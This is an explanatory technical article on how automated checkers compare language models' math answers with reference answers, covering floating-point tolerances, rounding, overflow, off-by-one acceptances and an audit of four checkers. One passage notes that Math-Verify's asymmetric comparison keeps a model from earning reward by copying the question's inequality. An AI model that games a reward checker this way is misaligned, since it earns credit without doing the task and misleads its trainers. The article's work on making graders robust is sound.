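# How reliable floating-point comparison is for checking symbolic mathematical answers

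## What an answer checker does and why it computes with numbers

An equivalence checker is a program that decides whether two mathematical answers denote the same object. One is the candidate answer, extracted from the text that a language model has written. The other is the reference answer, which the authors of the question stored with it. (From here on, "checker" alone means this kind of program.)

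Answer checkers are used both to score models and to train them. On a benchmark, a fixed collection of test questions, a model's score is the share of its answers that the checker accepts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts practice questions, the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. Engineers often use the same code for both. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) used Math-Verify, an open-source checker, to score 3,751 models for a public ranking. TorchRL, PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning, can also use Math-Verify to compare answers when it computes rewards.

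### From a page of text to a 1 or a 0

Suppose a question has the answer $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$, and the model writes a page of reasoning that ends with this formula. The prompt usually specifies where to put the answer so that the checker can find it easily. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), for example, prompts the model to reason step by step and put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a frame in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models write mathematics. The checker looks for the box, or for the last stretch of text that it can read as mathematics, and extracts the string `\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}`. A parser turns this string into a structured expression, here the product of the fraction 1/2 and the power $x^{1/2}$. Many checkers do this with SymPy, a Python library for computer algebra. The checker then compares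 the expression with the reference answer and returns 1 if it finds them equal and 0 if not.

A checker can fail to extract or parse an answer before it compares anything. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026), a benchmark of 35,368 symbolic problems in calculus and related subjects, reports how often each step succeeded. Extraction succeeded for 98% of responses. SymPy's parser failed on about 9% of the extracted formulas, so a language model translated those from LaTeX into SymPy code, without judging the mathematics. With that fallback, parsing succeeded in 96.1% of cases. The paper attributes most of the remaining failures to responses that contained no coherent answer.

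Older checkers did much worse. The one that Hugging Face replaced in 2025 expected a fixed closing sentence, and it extracted nothing from a response that ended in `\boxed{5}`. It parsed the equation $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$ as the number 0, and it judged $7\sqrt{0.5}$ different from $7\sqrt{1/2}$. After the change to Math-Verify, models were credited with solving an average of 61 more of the 1,324 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. Math-Verify's developers reported that figure, and it combines the effects of extraction, parsing and comparison, so we can't tell from it how many correct answers the old checker had rejected because of comparison alone.

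The reference answer must be parsed carefully too. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that, with Math-Verify computing rewards, parsing the stored answer directly could alter the expression. The fix was to wrap the reference in a box as well.

A false acceptance is a wrong answer marked right, and a false rejection is a right answer marked wrong. The verdict on $7\sqrt{0.5}$ was a clear false rejection, since the two numbers are identical. Hugging Face also lists the old checker's refusal to accept 0.333333 for 1/3. That case is less clear because the numbers differ, and whether the answer should be accepted depends on how much rounding the question allows. Both terms also assume that the reference answer is correct, which a checker cannot guarantee. Shalyt and colleagues found that OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems, had stored the answer $y =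 \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$ as "½, √x", with a stray comma that kept programs from recognising correct answers.

### Why text and algebra do not settle the matter

The simplest way to check an answer is to compare it with the reference answer as text. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) says that the checker in the official code of verl, a training library, relies mainly on string matching. String matching alone cannot identify `0.5` and `\frac{1}{2}` as the same number, because the two strings share no characters. Developers can add rules that rewrite answers before comparing them. *HARP* (2024), a benchmark of competition problems, first normalises both strings and then compares them as text and as SymPy expressions. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the manual for another checker, shows 1/2 being accepted for 0.5 and $y+x$ for $x+y$. But a formula can be written correctly in infinitely many ways,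 and text rules cover only those that developers anticipated.

So checkers use algebra, usually by subtracting one expression from the other, simplifying the difference, and checking whether the result is zero. *Equivalence answer tests*, part of the documentation for STACK, an online system that marks students' mathematics, describes this as the system's most commonly used test. ASyMOB applies it through SymPy's `simplify` function.

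How far apart two correct answers can look is clear from one of ASyMOB's own questions. The reference is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$. Mathematica, a commercial computer algebra system, solves the same question and returns

$$e^{\frac{1}{2}(\log x - 2\log 2)}.$$

A person can show in one line that the two expressions are equal. The exponent splits into $\frac{1}{2}\log x$ and $-\log 2$, whose exponentials are $\sqrt{x}$ and $\frac{1}{2}$, and the product of these is the reference answer. A simplifier has to find those steps among all the rewriting rules it might apply, and on harder formulas it may not.

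Shalyt and colleagues ran into this limit while building their harder problems. They complicated questions by inserting expressions that always equal 1, five of them in a "hard" class, and SymPy failed to recognise two of the five as 1. These are the two:

$$\frac{\tan x + \tan(x(Q-1))}{\left(1 - \tan x\,\tan(x(Q-1))\right)\tan(Qx)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sinh\left(\log\left(Qx + \sqrt{Q^2x^2+1}\right)\right)}{Qx}.$$

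The tangent expression is the addition formula from school trigonometry divided by itself. In the other expression, the logarithm is the inverse of sinh, so the numerator is just $Qx$. Both
 failures came from a set of five identities hand-picked to be awkward, so they don't show how often SymPy fails on ordinary answers, though the identities are still textbook mathematics.

Even a question about a single number can defeat the method. STACK's documentation gives an example from Cardano's *Ars Magna*:

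$$\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}+10}-\sqrt[3]{\sqrt{108}-10} = 2.$$

Maxima, the algebra system on which STACK runs, cannot prove the equation. It is true because the two cube roots are $\sqrt{3}+1$ and $\sqrt{3}-1$, as cubing them confirms. Rewriting every expression in one standard form to avoid such searches can be impractically slow. Comparing $(x-a)^{6000}$ with $(a-x)^{6000}$ this way, for example, requires multiplying out both powers. *HARP* limited every check to ten seconds because SymPy sometimes hung on complex expressions.

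If the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero, the expressions are equal, provided the simplifier has no bugs. If it does not, the expressions may be different, or the simplifier may have missed a step. A checker that returns 0 whichever of these happened will reject right answers. Better simplifiers would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because no program can decide every case for rich enough classes of formulas.

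One way around the difficulty is to restrict the questions, as FrontierMath does by keeping to answers that are numbers or objects SymPy can express. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects that this narrows what a benchmark can ask. It instead uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge the answers, and describes the results as nearly identical to those of human graders. Shalyt and colleagues avoid such judges because language models bring their own biases. The usual fallback is to compute numerical values. For $Q = 2$ and $x = 1$, the sinh expression comes to 2/2, and Cardano's difference comes to 2.7320508 − 0.7320508. STACK's documentation advises adding a numerical test in cases like Cardano's. *When2Think* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, runs two checkers side by side, Math-Verify and MARIO Eval, both of which combine symbolic comparison with numerical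 evaluation within a tolerance.

### The numbers a computer has

Numerical evaluation usually uses binary64, the standard 64-bit floating-point format, also called double precision. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines a floating-point number as an integer, the significand, multiplied by a power of the base. In binary64 the base is 2 and the significand has at most 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Every other real number must be rounded to a nearby floating-point number. For example, one third becomes 0.33333333333333331483.

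The move is small. *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), a chapter of Higham's textbook on numerical accuracy, proves that for every real number $x$ within the range of the format the rounded value is

$$fl(x) = x(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| < u, \qquad u = 2^{-53} \approx 1.11 \times 10^{-16}.$$

The constant $u$ is the unit roundoff. The IEEE 754 standard, which defines binary64, requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return the exact result, correctly rounded. The same bound therefore holds for each of these operations as long as the result stays in the normal range. It does not hold for a whole formula, because errors from earlier steps carry into later ones. Boldo and colleagues note that the standard only recommends correct rounding for functions such as the exponential and the sine.

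Because the bound is relative, the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their size. The gap is $2^{-52}$ (about $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$) between 1 and 2 and doubles at every power of two, so it is 1 between $2^{52}$ and $2^{53}$. Above $2^{53}$, binary64 cannot represent odd integers, so $2^{53}+1$ (9,007,199,254,740,993) rounds to the even number just below it. If that were the correct answer to a counting problem, a checker that converted both answers to binary64 would accept an answer too small by one, even with zero tolerance.

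The largest finite number in binary64 is about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, and a result beyond that overflows to a special value, infinity. For example, one of ASyMOB's generated limit problems has the answer $e^{838310/4}$, which has about 91,000 digits before the decimal point. Both this answer and the wrong answer $e^{838310/2}$ become infinity in binary64. Python's standard comparison function counts infinity as close to itself, so a checker that uses binary64 and this function would accept the wrong answer as correct.

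Operations with no real result, such as 0/0 or the square root of a negative number, give NaN ("not a number"). The standard makes NaN unequal to everything, including itself, which can cause a checker to reject a correct answer. For example, $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$ evaluates to NaN at $x = -4$ in real arithmetic, so a checker that tried this value would reject the formula even when comparing it with an identical copy.

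### How close counts as equal

Rounding can make two computed values differ even when the exact values are equal, so a program cannot just test whether they are identical. In binary64, for example, squaring $\sqrt{2}$ gives 2.0000000000000004. STACK's documentation lists 452 and $4.52 \times 10^2$ as a pair that fails its algebraic test, and advises teachers to use numerical tests for decimals. These tests accept a small difference, and there are two common ways to set the limit.

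An absolute tolerance $t$ is a fixed amount. The values $a$ and $b$ count as equal if

$$|a-b| \le t.$$

With $t = 0.01$, the checker accepts 3.14 for π because they differ by only about 0.0016. But it also accepts 0.009 for 0.001, even though 0.009 is nine times as large.

A relative tolerance $r$ is a fraction of the answer's size:

$$|a-b| \le r \cdot \max(|a|, |b|).$$

The disputed pair, 1/3 and 0.333333, differ by one millionth of their size. They count as equal with $r = 10^{-5}$ but not with $r = 10^{-9}$, so the verdict depends on a setting that somebody chose.

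Relative tolerance breaks down at zero. In binary64 the sine of π comes out as about $1.2 \times 10^{-16}$, because the stored π is slightly off. The difference from the true value 0 is then the whole of the larger number, and no $r$ below 1 will allow it. Barker (2015), in *PEP 485*, the proposal that gave Python its `isclose` function, therefore combines the two tests:

$$|a-b| \le \max\left(r \cdot \max(|a|, |b|),\; t\right).$$

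The default for $r$ is $10^{-9}$, about half the digits that binary64 carries. The default for $t$ is zero, so the problem at zero remains unless the user sets a non-zero value. Barker chose zero deliberately, arguing that $10^{-9}$ might suit numbers around 1 but would be far too large for numbers of that size. He also argues that a default that let wrong results through unnoticed would do more harm than one that failed at once and made the user choose. NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, has a non-zero default for $t$, $10^{-8}$, and adds the two allowances instead of taking the larger.

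### Plain numbers, constants and formulas

How much a numerical comparison can prove depends on what the checker is comparing. The easiest case is two plain numbers, such as 3/4 and 0.75. Comparing them takes very little computation, so for numbers of ordinary size the rounding error is tiny and well understood. The remaining issue is mostly one of policy, namely how many digits the question requires.

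Closed-form constants are harder to check. These are expressions without variables, built from roots, logarithms, π and the like, such as Cardano's difference of cube roots. Each has a single true value, but the program approximates it through several rounded steps. As a result, the computed values of two equal constants may differ in their last digits, and those of two different constants may agree in all sixteen digits that binary64 can hold.

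A formula with variables has no single value, so the checker has to pick a test point, which is a set of numbers to substitute for the variables, and compare the formulas there. At $x = 9$, both $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}$ and Mathematica's exponential give 1.5, but so does the wrong answer $x/6$. The checker needs another point, such as $x = 4$, to rule out $x/6$.

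## How current checkers compare two answers numerically

Several libraries for testing and training language models share a Python function, `math_equal`, that decides whether two answers match. inclusionAI includes a copy in AReaL, its open-source reinforcement learning system. A note at the top of the file traces the logic to the code released with MATH, a dataset of competition problems by Hendrycks and colleagues, and credits four later projects: CRITIC and ToRA from Microsoft, prm800k from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-Math. According to inclusionAI's *Evaluate*, the immediate source was the evaluation package of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models from Alibaba. AgentScope's *trinity.common.rewards.qwen25_eval module* is a simplified version of that package. The training library Trinity keeps it among its reward functions, so settings chosen for scoring finished models can also affect what new models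 learn.

### The `math_equal` grader

`math_equal` takes the candidate and reference answers as text and runs them through a series of tests. With one exception, it moves on to the next test if one fails, and it stops and treats the answers as equal as soon as one succeeds.

The function first compares the two strings, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. If the reference is a single letter from A to E, the question was probably multiple choice, so the function also compares the reference with the last standalone letter from A to E in the candidate.

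Then it tries to read both answers as plain numbers. It deletes commas, which turns 1,000 into 1000 but also turns the pair of roots "1,2" into 12. It converts both strings to binary64 and divides percentages by 100. The function then calls Python's `isclose` with a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, which is 100,000 times looser than Python's default. The absolute tolerance stays at zero, so only an exact 0 matches a reference of 0.

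By default, the function makes this comparison against the reference, the reference divided by 100, and the reference multiplied by 100. It therefore accepts 12 when the reference is 0.12, but it also accepts 500 and 0.05 when the right answer is 5. For references of 10,000 or more, the tolerance alone is wide enough to accept the neighbouring whole number. If all three comparisons fail, the function returns false at once, which is the exception mentioned above.

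In a comment, the developers note that the tolerance has a significant effect on results for GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. Just below the comment, a few disabled lines contain a different rule. It rounds the candidate to a whole number if the reference is whole, and otherwise to as many decimal places as the reference has. The disabled rule would reject 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, but the active rule accepts it.

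Answers that aren't plain numbers go through more text processing, some of which changes the mathematics. The function deletes all parentheses and braces from both strings and compares them again. This matches `2^{10}` with `2^10`, but it also turns $2(x+1)$ into $2x+1$, so the grader treats those two formulas as equal. The function splits coordinates and intervals at their commas and checks each part without comparing the brackets, so the open interval (0,1) is accepted as the closed interval [0,1]. The factor of 100 also applies to each part, so the point (1, 50) is accepted as (1, 0.5). For equations, the function allows a change of sign but no other factor, so $2x+2y=2$ does not match $x+y=1$. These errors don't come from rounding, but they affect the same score.

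If the text tests fail, `math_equal` uses SymPy. It tries three parsers, checks whether the resulting expressions are identical, and then runs SymPy's `equals` method and `simplify` on the difference. If these don't establish equality, it evaluates both expressions, converts the results to binary64 and applies the relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$ again. The candidate 0.3333 barely passes against a reference of `\frac{1}{3}`, because it differs from 1/3 by exactly one ten-thousandth of 1/3. The candidate 0.333 fails. This stage doesn't allow for a factor of 100, so 50 passes when the reference is "0.5" but fails when it is `\frac{1}{2}`.

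This numerical step works only on constants. If a formula still contains $x$, the conversion to binary64 raises an error, which the program ignores before moving on. `math_equal` does not choose test points itself, so its result for a formula with variables depends on what SymPy can establish. If the earlier checks fail for two matrices of the same shape, they still count as equal if their entries agree after rounding to three decimal places.

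The function counts any other answer as wrong. If the parsers fail, it keeps the answers as strings, which match only if they are identical. Users can turn on a one-second time limit for the SymPy stage, and a comparison that exceeds it also returns false. The caller then cannot tell whether false means the answer was wrong, the parsers could not read it, or the simplification was too slow.

Copies of the `math_equal` function no longer match. Some use a tolerance of a thousandth instead of a ten-thousandth when they compare constants. At least one rounds numbers below 1 to two significant figures and compares them before it applies the tolerance, so it treats 0.334 and 0.33 as equal. Two papers that report using `math_equal` may therefore have used different tolerances.

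Some graders are simpler. The sample in NVIDIA's *equivalence match*, a documentation page on building training environments, normalises both texts and compares them. If they differ, it converts them to binary64 and calls `isclose` with relative and absolute tolerances of $10^{-6}$. For numbers around 1 this is a hundred times stricter than `math_equal`, but it allows a small error when the right answer is 0. The sample rejects anything it cannot convert to a number. It also rejects infinities and NaN, so two answers cannot pass as equal just because both overflowed to infinity. The comparison function in cobi-inc's *math grader* has no tolerance. It simplifies the difference between the answers in SymPy and accepts only zero.

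### Math-Verify and its two settings

Math-Verify, the checker that Hugging Face introduced for its leaderboard, relies more on parsed expressions. According to its manual, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the library first compares the normalised strings and checks whether the two SymPy expressions have the same structure, which is enough to recognise $a+b$ as $b+a$. For numerical expressions, the manual then lists a test for equality within a chosen precision and a test for whether the difference simplifies to zero. Passing either is enough, so two different constants that agree to the chosen precision pass even if simplification would show that they differ.

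The library compares finite sets element by element, matrices entry by entry, and interval endpoints with the same numerical precision as single numbers. It also treats $a \le b$ and $b \ge a$ as equivalent.

Two settings control the numerical test in CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, a wrapper that makes Math-Verify available in a framework for AI agents. `float_rounding` is the number of decimal places to which the checker rounds floating-point numbers, and its default is 6. `numeric_precision` is the precision of the numerical evaluation, and its default is 15 digits, slightly less than binary64 can hold.

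Rounding to six places and then testing for equality,

$$\mathrm{round}_6(a) = \mathrm{round}_6(b),$$

is a different rule from a tolerance. The numbers 0.12345649 and 0.12345651 differ by only $2 \times 10^{-8}$, but they round to 0.123456 and 0.123457 and so count as different. The numbers 0.12345651 and 0.12345749 are 49 times further apart and both round to 0.123457. What matters is whether a rounding boundary happens to fall between the two values.

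The rule also compares answers in absolute terms, so its strictness depends on the size of the answer. A candidate for 1/3 needs six correct digits, so 0.333333 passes and 0.33333 fails. A candidate for 1,000,000/3 needs twelve. Numbers smaller than $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in magnitude all round to zero, so they match each other.

Rounding to six decimal places can also be too strict when the reference answer has fewer digits. Suppose the reference is 33.3 and a model gives the exact value, 100/3. The model's answer rounds to 33.333333, so the two don't match. `math_equal` would also reject it, because the difference is about a thousandth of the answer, which exceeds its tolerance. This pair appears among the disabled test cases in inclusionAI's copy. Hugging Face advises users whose reference answers contain decimals to set the precision to suit them. Somebody has to inspect the references to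 do that, and one setting may not suit a whole dataset, since some answers may be stored to three digits and others to ten.

Math-Verify's result also depends on which answer is the reference. It accepts the interval $(1, 2)$ when the reference is the inequality $1 < x < 2$, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. The developers chose this so that a model asked to solve an inequality can't earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question. Similarly, the chain $a + 2z = 2z + a = 101$ passes when the reference is 101, but 101 alone fails when the reference is the chain. The developers assume that the reference is the tidier of the two answers. For training, they also recommend switching off the repair of malformed LaTeX operators so that the model is rewarded only for valid LaTeX.

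Hugging Face compares Math-Verify with other checkers on the MATH dataset and reports scores of 13.28% with Math-Verify, 12.88% with Qwen's evaluator and 8.02% with an older evaluation harness. A higher score doesn't prove that a checker is more accurate, because accepting wrong answers also raises the score.

### Substituting random numbers

The checkers described so far compare constants numerically but mostly use algebra to compare formulas with variables. ASyMOB, by Shalyt and colleagues, also compares such formulas numerically. Its answers may contain $x$ and several symbolic parameters, and its checker applies two tests to each answer.

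The symbolic test is the standard check that the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. The numerical test substitutes a random value for each variable in both expressions and checks whether the results differ by less than 0.002%, a relative tolerance of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The checker repeats this five times to make a coincidental match less likely. It uses both tests to avoid false rejections, since the numerical test can accept a correct answer that SymPy fails to simplify.

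Five draws add nothing if the answer has no variables, because the checker computes the same two numbers each time. Many of the benchmark's limit problems have constant answers, such as $e^{1/4}$. For these, the numerical test amounts to a single comparison with a tolerance, much like the last step of `math_equal` but five times stricter.

Indefinite integrals need a separate rule because their answers are unique only up to an added constant. For example, $\sin^2 x$ and $-\cos^2 x$ are both correct integrals of $2 \sin x \cos x$, although they never have the same value. The symbolic test accordingly accepts a difference that simplifies to any constant. The numerical test computes the difference at each of the five points and requires it to be the same every time:

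| $x$ | $\sin^2 x$ (reference) | $-\cos^2 x$ (correct) | Difference | $-\cos 2x$ (wrong) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7081 | −0.2919 | 1.0000 | 0.4161 | 0.2919 |
| 2 | 0.8268 | −0.1732 | 1.0000 | 0.6536 | 0.1732 |

The wrong candidate lacks a factor of ½, and two points are enough to detect the error. Rounding makes the differences only approximately constant even for a correct answer, so this test also needs a tolerance.

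The rule can also fail when the constant differs between intervals. Both $\arctan x$ and $-\arctan(1/x)$ are integrals of $1/(1+x^2)$ wherever they are defined, but their difference is $\pi/2$ for positive $x$ and $-\pi/2$ for negative $x$. A checker would accept one in place of the other if it sampled only positive points, but reject it if it sampled points of both signs.

When SymPy cannot parse an answer, `math_equal` usually marks it wrong, whereas ASyMOB uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to translate it. This keeps correct answers from being marked wrong because they couldn't be parsed, but the verdict then depends on the model translating the formula accurately.

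### Checkers joined by "or"

Some pipelines run a second checker when the first rejects an answer, in case the first has rejected a correct form that the second would accept. Meta's pipeline for CWM, a language model for code, combines two checkers this way and accepts an answer if either does.

The cost is that false acceptances accumulate. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of wrong answers that the two checkers accept, and $p_{12}$ the share that both accept. Joined by "or", they accept

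$$p_1 + p_2 - p_{12}$$

of the wrong answers. If one checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and the other 3%, the pair accepts somewhere between 3% and 5%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. A right answer, on the other hand, now fails only if both reject it. Joining checkers therefore makes sense when false rejections are the main problem and each checker seldom accepts a wrong answer. It makes less sense when one of them has a loose tolerance, because the stricter checker cannot overrule it.

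`math_equal` is mostly a chain of tests joined by "or". Each test added to accept another correct form, such as comparing the answers with parentheses deleted, also accepts some wrong answers.

In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) tested fifteen AI systems on 133 research-level problems, with and without access to SageMath, an open-source computer algebra system. They kept only problems whose answers they could write as SymPy objects, and they required the systems to answer in a form that SymPy could parse.

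Snopov and Magai's first stage simplifies the difference between the two expressions and accepts the answer if the result is zero. If an answer has several components, it compares them one at a time. Simplification may miss an equality, so a rejected answer goes to three model judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each judge gives a verdict with a short justification, and the majority decides. Snopov and Magai also inspected 30% of these cases by hand and used their own verdict wherever they had one.

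This ordering puts the most trustworthy test first, because a difference that simplifies to zero is strong evidence that the two answers are equal, and the judges cannot overturn it. The judging step is weaker. The judges see only answers that the algebra failed to confirm, so every mistake they make in the candidate's favour adds a false acceptance, and nobody checked the vote in 70% of these cases. All three judges are also among the fifteen systems being compared, which makes it harder to rule out that they favour answers like their own.

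The pipeline goes directly from a symbolic check to a judge, without a numerical test in between. For constants, such a test would take little computation and often settle the question. If a reliable evaluation gives 2.71 for one expression and 2.74 for the other, the expressions are different and no judge is needed.

### What homework systems do

University homework systems were comparing students' formulas by computer long before language models' answers needed marking. The developers of STACK, one such system, separate exact answers from decimals, and STACK's *Numerical rounding* explains why teachers should keep the algebraic test for exact answers.

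The page gives an example that looks harmless. A teacher computes the probability of a remaining outcome as

$$1 - (0.29 + 0.18 + 0.35).$$

Maxima displays the result as 0.18, but none of these decimals has an exact binary form, and subtracting 0.18 from the result leaves about $5.55 \times 10^{-17}$. The algebraic test requires a difference of exactly zero, so it marks a student's answer of 0.18 wrong. `math_equal` avoids this error because it compares plain numbers within a tolerance before trying any algebra.

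Lists of decimals take more work because STACK's numerical tests accept only single numbers. The documentation suggests that teachers subtract one list from the other, add up the squares of the differences and require the total to be below $10^{-10}$. This allows a combined error, the square root of that total, of up to $10^{-5}$, which is easy to overlook when choosing the limit. A teacher can instead test the largest single error.

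The page also describes more than one way to round. Maxima's `round` function takes a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so 2.5 becomes 2. STACK's own function for significant figures rounds halves up, so 2.5 becomes 3. A checker that compares rounded answers can therefore reject a correct one because the question's author followed a different convention.

WeBWorK, another homework system, compares formulas much as ASyMOB does, by evaluating the student's formula and the reference at random test points and accepting differences within a tolerance. It differs from the AI pipelines mainly in who chooses the settings. A homework author can pick a test and a tolerance to suit each question's answer, while an engineer who runs `math_equal` over a benchmark typically applies one tolerance to thousands of answers, including counts, measurements and closed formulas. NVIDIA advises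 its users to choose tolerances from the task's units and expected precision, as a homework author would.

### The settings side by side

In the table, "points" means test points that the checker itself chooses for formulas with variables. The Math-Verify row uses the default settings of CAMEL-AI's wrapper.

| System | Objects compared | Tolerance | Points | Precision | If parsing or evaluation fails |
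|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `math_equal`, copy by inclusionAI | Numbers, constants, formulas, tuples, equations, matrices | Relative $10^{-4}$; plain numbers also against the reference × 100 and ÷ 100; some matrices to 3 decimal places | None | binary64 | Rejects, also after 1 second if the time limit is on |
| Sample by NVIDIA | Plain numbers | Relative and absolute $10^{-6}$ | None | binary64 | Rejects |
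| Math-Verify, as set by CAMEL-AI | Numbers, constants, formulas, sets, intervals, matrices, inequalities | Equal after rounding to 6 decimal places | None | 15 digits | Tries other comparison methods |
| ASyMOB, by Shalyt and colleagues | Constants and formulas | Relative $2 \times 10^{-5}$; for indefinite integrals, the same difference each time | 5, random | SymPy's numerical evaluation | A language model translates answers that SymPy cannot parse |
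| Pipeline by Snopov and Magai | Constants and formulas, by component | None; the difference must simplify to zero | None | Exact algebra | Three model judges vote on unconfirmed answers |
| Numerical tests in STACK | Single decimal numbers | Set by the question's author | None | Maxima's floating-point numbers | Lists need a test that the author writes |

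## Wrong answers accepted because they are close

A set of 14 elements has $2^{14}-1 = 16{,}383$ non-empty subsets. A common mistake is to count the empty set as well and answer 16,384. The two numbers differ by about 6 parts in 100,000, so `math_equal`, with its relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, accepts the mistake. For a set of 13 elements, the same mistake gives 8,192 instead of 8,191. These differ by about 12 parts in 100,000, so `math_equal` rejects the mistake.

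The wrong answer passes only because the tolerance is too wide. Rounding plays no part, since binary64 represents all four numbers exactly and the checker computes their differences without error.

### Whole numbers

Write $c$ for the candidate answer, $r$ for the reference answer and $\tau$ for the relative tolerance. The checker accepts $c$ if

$$|c-r| \le \tau|r|.$$

If the candidate is off by one, the left side is 1, and the condition becomes

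$$|r| \ge \frac{1}{\tau}.$$

So an off-by-one answer passes exactly when the correct answer is at least $1/\tau$. For $\tau = 10^{-4}$, that threshold is 10,000. For the 0.002% that ASyMOB uses, it is 50,000, though an off-by-one answer still fails at exactly 50,000 because ASyMOB requires the difference to be smaller than the limit.

Larger references let in more than the immediate neighbours. All whole numbers within $\tau|r|$ of the reference pass, which makes about $2\tau|r|$ wrong ones:

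| Tolerance $\tau$ | Off-by-one answers pass from | Wrong whole numbers accepted when the reference is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 200 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 50,000 | 40 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

The tolerance is a fraction of some number, and the choice of number makes almost no difference. Barker compares four choices: one of the two values, the larger, the smaller and their average. Switching between them moves the threshold by at most one. Python uses the larger value, so at $\tau = 10^{-4}$ it accepts 10,000 for 9,999 but not for 9,998. A checker tests an answer against a known number, which Barker remarks is the natural scale in such cases, but he found the distinction too slight to matter for tolerances this small.

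Off-by-one errors are common in counting problems. In long arithmetic, the typical error is a wrong digit near the end, and a relative tolerance accepts that too. The product of 1,234 and 5,678 is 7,006,652. At $\tau = 10^{-4}$, a checker accepts everything from 7,005,952 to 7,007,352, so a model can get the last two digits wrong and still be marked correct. A question with large numbers usually tests whether the model can carry out the arithmetic, and the tolerance hides the errors that the question was meant to expose. This is probably why the comment in inclusionAI's *AReaL* singles out GSM-Hard, with its large numbers, as sensitive to the setting.

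Storing the reference as a formula doesn't prevent this error. If the reference is `2^{14}-1`, `math_equal` can't parse it as a plain number and passes it to SymPy, which calculates that the candidate 16,384 differs from it by exactly 1. This proves the answer wrong, but because the tests are joined by "or", the program still runs the numerical comparison and accepts the answer.

### Small answers

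An absolute tolerance has the opposite fault of accepting wrong answers when the numbers are small, because small numbers can differ by less than the limit. With a limit below 1, it never accepts a whole number that is off by one, whatever its size, as long as binary64 can represent the numbers exactly.

The chance of winning a lottery in which six numbers are drawn from 49 is 1 in 13,983,816, or about $7.15 \times 10^{-8}$. A model that wrongly counts the order of the draw gets $9.9 \times 10^{-11}$, which is 720 times too small. NVIDIA's published sample grader accepts this answer because it allows an absolute difference of $10^{-6}$. It would also accept 0, or ten times the right answer. CAMEL-AI's wrapper for Math-Verify rounds decimal answers to six places by default, so it also accepts the miscounted answer and 0, but it rejects ten times the right answer, which rounds to 0.000001.

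Adding a relative tolerance doesn't stop the absolute tolerance from accepting wrong answers when the correct answer is small, because the checker uses whichever tolerance is larger. If both are set to $10^{-6}$, the absolute tolerance applies to every answer between -1 and 1. That tolerance is 1% of an answer of $10^{-4}$ and 100% of an answer of $10^{-6}$.

NumPy's documentation warns about the default tolerance of its comparison function, which is $10^{-8} + 10^{-5}|r|$ for a reference value $r$. The fixed term is larger than the relative term when $|r|$ is below $10^{-3}$. The documentation gives $10^{-9}$ and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ as a pair that counts as close but hardly should. In another of its examples, the function accepts $10^{-8}$ for a reference value of $10^{-9}$, which is ten times too large. While writing his proposal for Python, Barker resolved to recheck many of his own tests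 that relied on NumPy's default to see whether it had been appropriate.

*Comparing floating-point numbers*, a page in the manual for the statistical modelling language Stan, states that absolute tolerances work when the programmer knows the scale of the numbers. Someone writing a single homework question knows that scale. A benchmark that mixes lottery odds with populations has no single scale, so neither an absolute nor a relative tolerance suits all of its answers.

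### An audit of four checkers

An audit from September 2026 used metamorphic testing to measure how often widely used checkers make such errors. Software engineers use this method when they have no independent way to know a program's correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020) illustrates this with a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping two equations doesn't change the solution, so if the program returns a different one after the swap, it has a bug. The tester can find this bug without solving the system.

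The audit applied the idea to answer checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers with 43 transformations. Some transformations keep the meaning by construction, such as replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction larger. If a checker rejects one of these variants, that is a false rejection, and nobody needs to review the case to confirm it. Other transformations change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a whole number, so any acceptance is a false acceptance.

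Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, one for plain expressions and one for LaTeX. The third, strip-string, is text-based. The fourth, sympy-cascade, runs a series of tests, including a numerical comparison with a relative tolerance, much like `math_equal`.

These are the shares of off-by-one answers that they accepted:

| Size of the reference | sympy-cascade | The other three checkers |
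|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 or more | 100% | 0% |

The step is exactly at $1/\tau$, which is 10,000 for a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. Averaging over all questions would hide it, and so would testing only on questions with small answers. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular source of benchmark questions, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so validating this checker on them would reveal no wrongly accepted off-by-one answers.

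Acceptance of equivalent rewrites varied much more, from 53.8% for the strictest checker to 95.2% for the most lenient on identical inputs. Even the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs. Engineers had earlier reported that one evaluation harness accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers and had blamed LaTeX parsing. The audit suggests that such a figure describes one program rather than the difficulty of the task.

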